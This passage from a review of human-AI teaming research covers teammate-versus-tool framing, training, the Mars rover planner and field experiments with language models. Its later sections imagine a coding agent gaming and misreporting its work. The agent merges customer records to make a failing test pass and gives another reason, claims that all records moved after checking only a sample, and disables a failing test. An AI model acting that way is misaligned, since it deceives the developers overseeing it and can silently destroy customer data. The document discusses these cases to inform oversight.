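Their opinions differed more. People who had been told that the pilot was synthetic were more likely to call it a good team member and to want to work with it again. By the last mission, they also reported a lower workload. Cooke and colleagues thought they were impressed with the automation, which is understandable because the pilot was actually a competent human and would have seemed remarkably capable for a computer program in the early 2010s. These crews also gave more suggestions, 696 against 511, which the researchers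 read as a wish to control the machine. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is a poor basis for claims about how people treat machines.

It is also unclear how many people believed the story. At the end, 90% of those told that the pilot was a computer said they had at some point suspected it was human. The true figure may be much lower, because the question suggested the idea to them. But if most of them did disbelieve the story, the nearly equal scores are little evidence about the effect of believing it.

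### Training people to work with agents

Agreeing on roles takes a few minutes. Training can do more, and people may need it. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a study by Kelly and colleagues in which people overestimated their AI teammates and expected an AI that was good at one kind of problem to be good at others. Repeated feedback did not fully correct these misjudgments, which will lead people to give agents the wrong tasks.

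Flathmann and colleagues found signs that people who trained with other people later did worse in teams with AI, possibly because they had learned to expect things that an AI partner does not do. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigates whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills needed to work with an agent.

The most favorable result for treating AI as a teammate comes from a 2025 training study by Lancaster and colleagues. People trained to work with AI as a teammate performed better in the long run and were more satisfied than people trained to use it as a tool. This goes beyond what Walliser's group found for framing alone. But the review attributes the benefit to explicit strategies for coordinating with the AI and to clearer expectations of it. If that is right, a course that taught the same content but called the AI a tool might work just as well. Adding a third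 group that took such a course would test this.

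## Whether AI agents should be treated as teammates

Lancaster's training study suggests that people may gain from learning to work with AI as a teammate, but some researchers think the word "teammate" does harm. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, traces the disagreement to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague that would join people in making decisions, while Douglas Engelbart wanted systems that extend human abilities and stay under human control. The question was still open when a human-factors journal published a set of essays on it, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

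The dispute combines three questions: how to design machines, how users react to them, and who is responsible for mistakes. A person can reasonably favor treating agents as teammates on one question and oppose it on another.

### Does the word lead to worse designs?

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers who think of a machine as a teammate tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better, such as searching huge databases or using sensors far sharper than human senses. One team designed a rescue robot that sent its operators text descriptions of what its camera saw, when a photograph would have shown them more, and faster. Shneiderman prefers the word "supertool" and admires machines like the da Vinci surgical robot, which lets a surgeon at a console make precise movements in small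 spaces inside the body.

The NeoCITIES experiment supports part of this argument. Its agents could not chat, so a machine evidently doesn't have to converse like a person to be useful in a team.

Johnson and Vera argued for teaming in 2019, before Shneiderman's book appeared. They argued that a person and a machine who rely on each other's work have to coordinate, so the machine needs coordination skills as well as the skills for its own task. This argument does not depend on the word "teammate." They compare this kind of work to playing a duet, which takes more than two people who can each play the piece alone.

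Their best example is a planning program that NASA's Ames Research Center supplied for the Mars Exploration Rovers in 2002. Engineers entered the day's activities and constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, and pressed a button marked "Plan All." The program fitted in as much science as possible but rearranged everything. The engineers found the result extremely hard to check or change. They called the program "the blender," and the mission nearly dropped it before the rovers landed.

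The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction watched them work and decided that pinning would not solve the real problem. Together with the AI team, they changed the algorithm to move the engineers' placements as little as possible while still optimizing the plan. Engineers could then make plans much faster than expected, and NASA used the program for later Mars missions and for crew schedules on the International Space Station.

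Shneiderman also writes about the Mars rovers, which he calls advanced automation rather than teammates. But the story of the planner doesn't conflict with his advice. The improved program still did what computers do well, and it gave the engineers more control. Whether the word "teammate" pushes designers toward imitating people is still in dispute. Shneiderman's examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

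### What people expect, and who is responsible

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that team members need. In a passage that Shneiderman quotes, they add that calling a robot a teammate encourages people to treat it like a human teammate, and that people react badly when it falls short.

A common argument for treating AI agents as teammates is that search-and-rescue teams include dogs. A contributor makes this point in *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), an online discussion among human-factors specialists. Johnson and Vera thought dogs were much better teammates than the most sophisticated technology then in use. The comparison shows that a teammate need not have a human mind, but it doesn't remove the problem of false expectations. Dog handlers know roughly what a dog can do, whereas fluent English can make an AI agent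 seem more capable than it is.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, similarly argues in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* that calling current AI a partner anthropomorphizes it, and that people should treat it as a powerful tool whose output they weigh carefully. He has seen AI have too much influence on criminal sentencing, and some doctors discount it too heavily. Courts do not usually regard sentencing software as a colleague, so people can evidently rely too much on a machine without thinking of it as a partner.

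How people regard a machine may matter more when they disagree with it. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, propose that people who see an AI as a tool treat a disagreement as a technical matter to be settled by going back to the data. People who see it as humanlike may take the disagreement more personally and decide that the machine is being unsupportive. This theory is preliminary, but if it is right, the teammate view has a drawback that would not show up in an experiment where the person and the machine seldom disagree. *What's in a Name?* (2026) notes that use of the term "AI teammate" has outpaced the evidence about it.

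A machine could do everything a good teammate does and still be unable to answer for a mistake. Shneiderman points out that no legal system holds computers liable, and he quotes the AI researcher Margaret Boden: "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." He also notes that the US Air Force began calling its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" to make clear that their pilots are responsible for them.

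Supporters of teaming can accept all of this. According to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, seeing AI as a prospective teammate does not imply that it has humanlike agency, but does make it necessary to clarify who has authority and who is responsible. Calling the AI a teammate would not clarify either. For example, an operator who gets ten seconds to approve an AI planner's diversion is poorly placed to answer for it, whether the planner is called a teammate or a tool.

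### A coding agent with six hours of work

Suppose a hotel-booking company asks a coding agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. The job will take about six hours, and the developer in charge has other work to do.

They would start with a play, a named plan like the ones NASA's operators called from a menu. In a play called "database move," the agent lists every part of the website that uses the old database, writes the new code, tests it on a copy of the records and stops. The developer reviews the results before the agent changes the live site, and only the developer may delete the old records.

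The agent should stop before any step that is hard to undo, and before choices that will shape hours of later work, such as how to organize the new database. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent's early outputs can contain implicit commitments that limit what it can do later. A developer who sees only the finished work may find that one early choice has made most of it unusable.

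Adding more stops does not always make the work safer. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that repeated approval requests burden users, and that passing a decision to a person achieves little if the person lacks the time or context to make it. If the agent asked permission for each of 300 edits, the developer would probably soon approve them unread. In their example, a personal assistant may reschedule a routine appointment by itself but should ask before canceling an important meeting. Similarly, the play could let the agent edit the copy freely and require approval for any change to the live site.

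The agent and the developer also need a shared mental model of the project. Suppose some customers have the same email address because one travel agency books for all of them. An agent without this information might merge their records as duplicates, and its tests would pass if none covered this case.

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice that could prevent this. The small scientific team it studied used "question loops," in which an agent asked structured questions one at a time before starting an analysis. The team discussed the answers and wrote them into a specification for the agent to follow. Three members of the team gave three different answers to one of the questions. At the booking company, a question such as "Can two customers share an email address?" might also draw different answers.

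But written knowledge goes out of date. Lindley's group, at Microsoft Research, kept its goals, specifications and meeting transcripts in a store shared by people and agents. The written goals often stayed the same while the researchers' thinking changed, and the agents consulted the goals first. The newer thinking was somewhere in 186 meeting transcripts. Lindley and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that giving agents files of background information made them more expensive to run and did not generally help them succeed. The developer's notes should therefore probably be short and focus on what the agent cannot learn from the code, such as why customers share addresses.

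To make its work observable, the agent could save its changes in small, labeled batches, each with its test results and any assumptions it made. The developer could then inspect the risky batches closely and skim the rest. Without something like this, people quickly lose track of the work. Members of a machine-learning team told Lindley's group that agents increased the team's output and widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. The agent also needs to observe people, for instance to see that another developer has just edited the same file.

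To be more predictable, the agent could state which files it will change next and when it expects to need a decision, so the developer can plan to be free then. Unlike NASA's checklists, which could not branch, a coding agent can revise its plan when a test fails. This makes it more capable but harder to predict, so it should report any significant change of plan right away.

A directable agent must let people change its task partway through, as well as stop it. Suppose the developer learns after three hours that the records of European customers have to go on a separate server. The agent should pause at a safe point, show which batches the new rule affects and leave the others alone. If the developer has already corrected some code by hand, the agent should keep the correction and fit its own changes around it, much as the improved Mars planner kept the engineers' placements.

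The developer can use this arrangement without regarding the agent as a colleague, and Shneiderman could accept every part of it as good design for a supertool.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

In slides from 2017, NASA researchers doubted that two-way communication would suit neural networks, the family of programs that includes today's language models. Conversation is no longer the obstacle, since an operator can tell a language model in a sentence that a hospital has no heart specialist on duty, which the diversion planner's sliders did not allow, and the model can reply with a sensible question.

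But the planner's explanation, the table of factors and weights, came directly from the calculation, whereas a language model explains a decision by generating more text, which may not describe what produced the decision. Mirsky and colleagues report that models' written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced an answer, and that a fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even if the explanation doesn't identify its real basis. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that support decisions, calls this kind of problem a "fluency trap," which often raises trust without improving decisions.

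Suppose the agent in the database example reports that it merged some records to remove duplicates, but it may have merged them because this made a failing test pass. A developer who believes the explanation will check that the duplicates are gone and may not notice that several real customers have disappeared. Comparing the number of customers before and after the move would be safer. The developer could also remove the failing test, run the step again and see whether the agent still merges the records. If it doesn't, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

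An agent's account of its results can be unreliable too. The coding agent might report that every customer record had moved correctly when it had compared only a small sample. A developer who read only the report would trust the work too much. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

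Fluent conversation can also hide a failure to check that both sides mean the same thing. People check constantly by asking questions and acknowledging what they have heard. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did so less than people and seemed to respond as if understanding already existed. The synthetic pilot in Cooke's drone crews had trouble with ordinary language, so its limits were obvious to its teammates. A language model's misunderstanding is easier to overlook because its reply sounds reasonable.

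### Experiments with language-model partners

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested how a language model affects professional work in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 776 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They developed ideas for real products, working alone or in pairs made up of one commercial employee and one from research and development. The researchers randomly chose which individuals and pairs could use a chatbot based on GPT-4.

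Compared with the work of individuals without AI, the work of pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, that of individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and that of pairs with AI 0.39 higher. On average, one person with a chatbot therefore did at least as well as two people without one, and adding a second person to the one with a chatbot barely changed the score. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas that ranked in the top tenth.

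The chatbot also seemed to provide some of what a colleague from another department would contribute. Without it, research and development staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced when they used it.

The results are good evidence that access to a language model improved this kind of work. Despite the title, the experiment did not test whether it helps to regard AI as a teammate, because the researchers did not compare people who thought of the chatbot as a teammate with people who thought of it as a tool. The chatbot answered when asked and had no distinct role, so it would not meet the level 5 definition of an autonomous agent.

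In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,310 people to create advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. Partners exchanged messages and edited the text and pictures in a shared workspace. The pairs made 11,138 ads.

Teams with an agent communicated 137% more than all-human teams, although the people in them sent 23% fewer social messages. In Cooke's drone study, by contrast, crews with the synthetic pilot exchanged the fewest status updates. The extra messages do not necessarily mean better coordination, since some may have been instructions a human partner would not have needed.

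The teams with an agent produced 60% more per worker and wrote better text, but the all-human teams made better pictures. When Ju and Aral ran the ads online, with about five million views in total, the two kinds of team did about equally well. If "worker" means a person, one person with an agent made 160 ads for every 100 made by each person in an all-human pair, or 200 by the pair together. The agent would therefore have saved labor without fully replacing the second person's output.

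A broader study from the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, however, found that people and AI working together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two working alone, Communications of the ACM reports. A mixed team can do much better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone, as the mixed teams in NeoCITIES did. Dell'Acqua's experiment had no AI-only group, so it cannot show how much the people added to what the model could do.

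AI has advanced a great deal since both field experiments. The tasks were also short, and people could examine each piece of work as it appeared. The results are therefore weak evidence about supervising an agent that works alone for six hours.

### What carries over from earlier research

Papers from 2026 on human-agent teams keep much of the older framework. Lou and colleagues, for example, start from situation awareness. But a person working with a coding agent has to follow both the state of the work and a plan that the agent keeps revising.

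They are less confident that people and agents will understand each other better as they work together repeatedly. The agent may change between sessions because its developer has updated the model or given it new tools. Someone who has spent a month learning where an agent tends to fail may find that this knowledge no longer applies, as in the experiments by Bansal's group.

Lou's group also points out that a person and an agent can agree about the goal and the current situation but disagree about what the agent may do next. In the database example, both might see that the tests have passed, but the agent might then switch the live site to the new database at noon, when the developer had expected to wait until night. More information about the state of the work would not prevent this, but a play would, because it provides an agreement about who may order the switch.

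Teams in most human-autonomy teaming experiments worked together for only a few hours, so the experiments could not reveal a problem that arises in longer projects. In the scientific team that Lindley's group studied, people who handed over agent-written code often explained what it did but not why, which left the next person little basis for deciding whether it was still suitable. Lindley and colleagues recommend that teams check their shared understanding at "consequential moments," when acting on an outdated assumption would be hard to undo or would affect other people's work. The recommendation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it, and it comes from three small case studies, one of which was of the researchers' own workplace.

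Klein's group asked in 2004 that anyone who can no longer keep to an agreement tell the others, and this requirement applies to AI agents with little change. Mirsky and colleagues find that connecting agents to one another and to software tools does not establish who is responsible for a task, or how the plan should change when someone cannot complete it. If a coding agent can't make a test pass, it should tell the developer. If it turns off the test instead, the developer may put the new database into service believing the job is finished.
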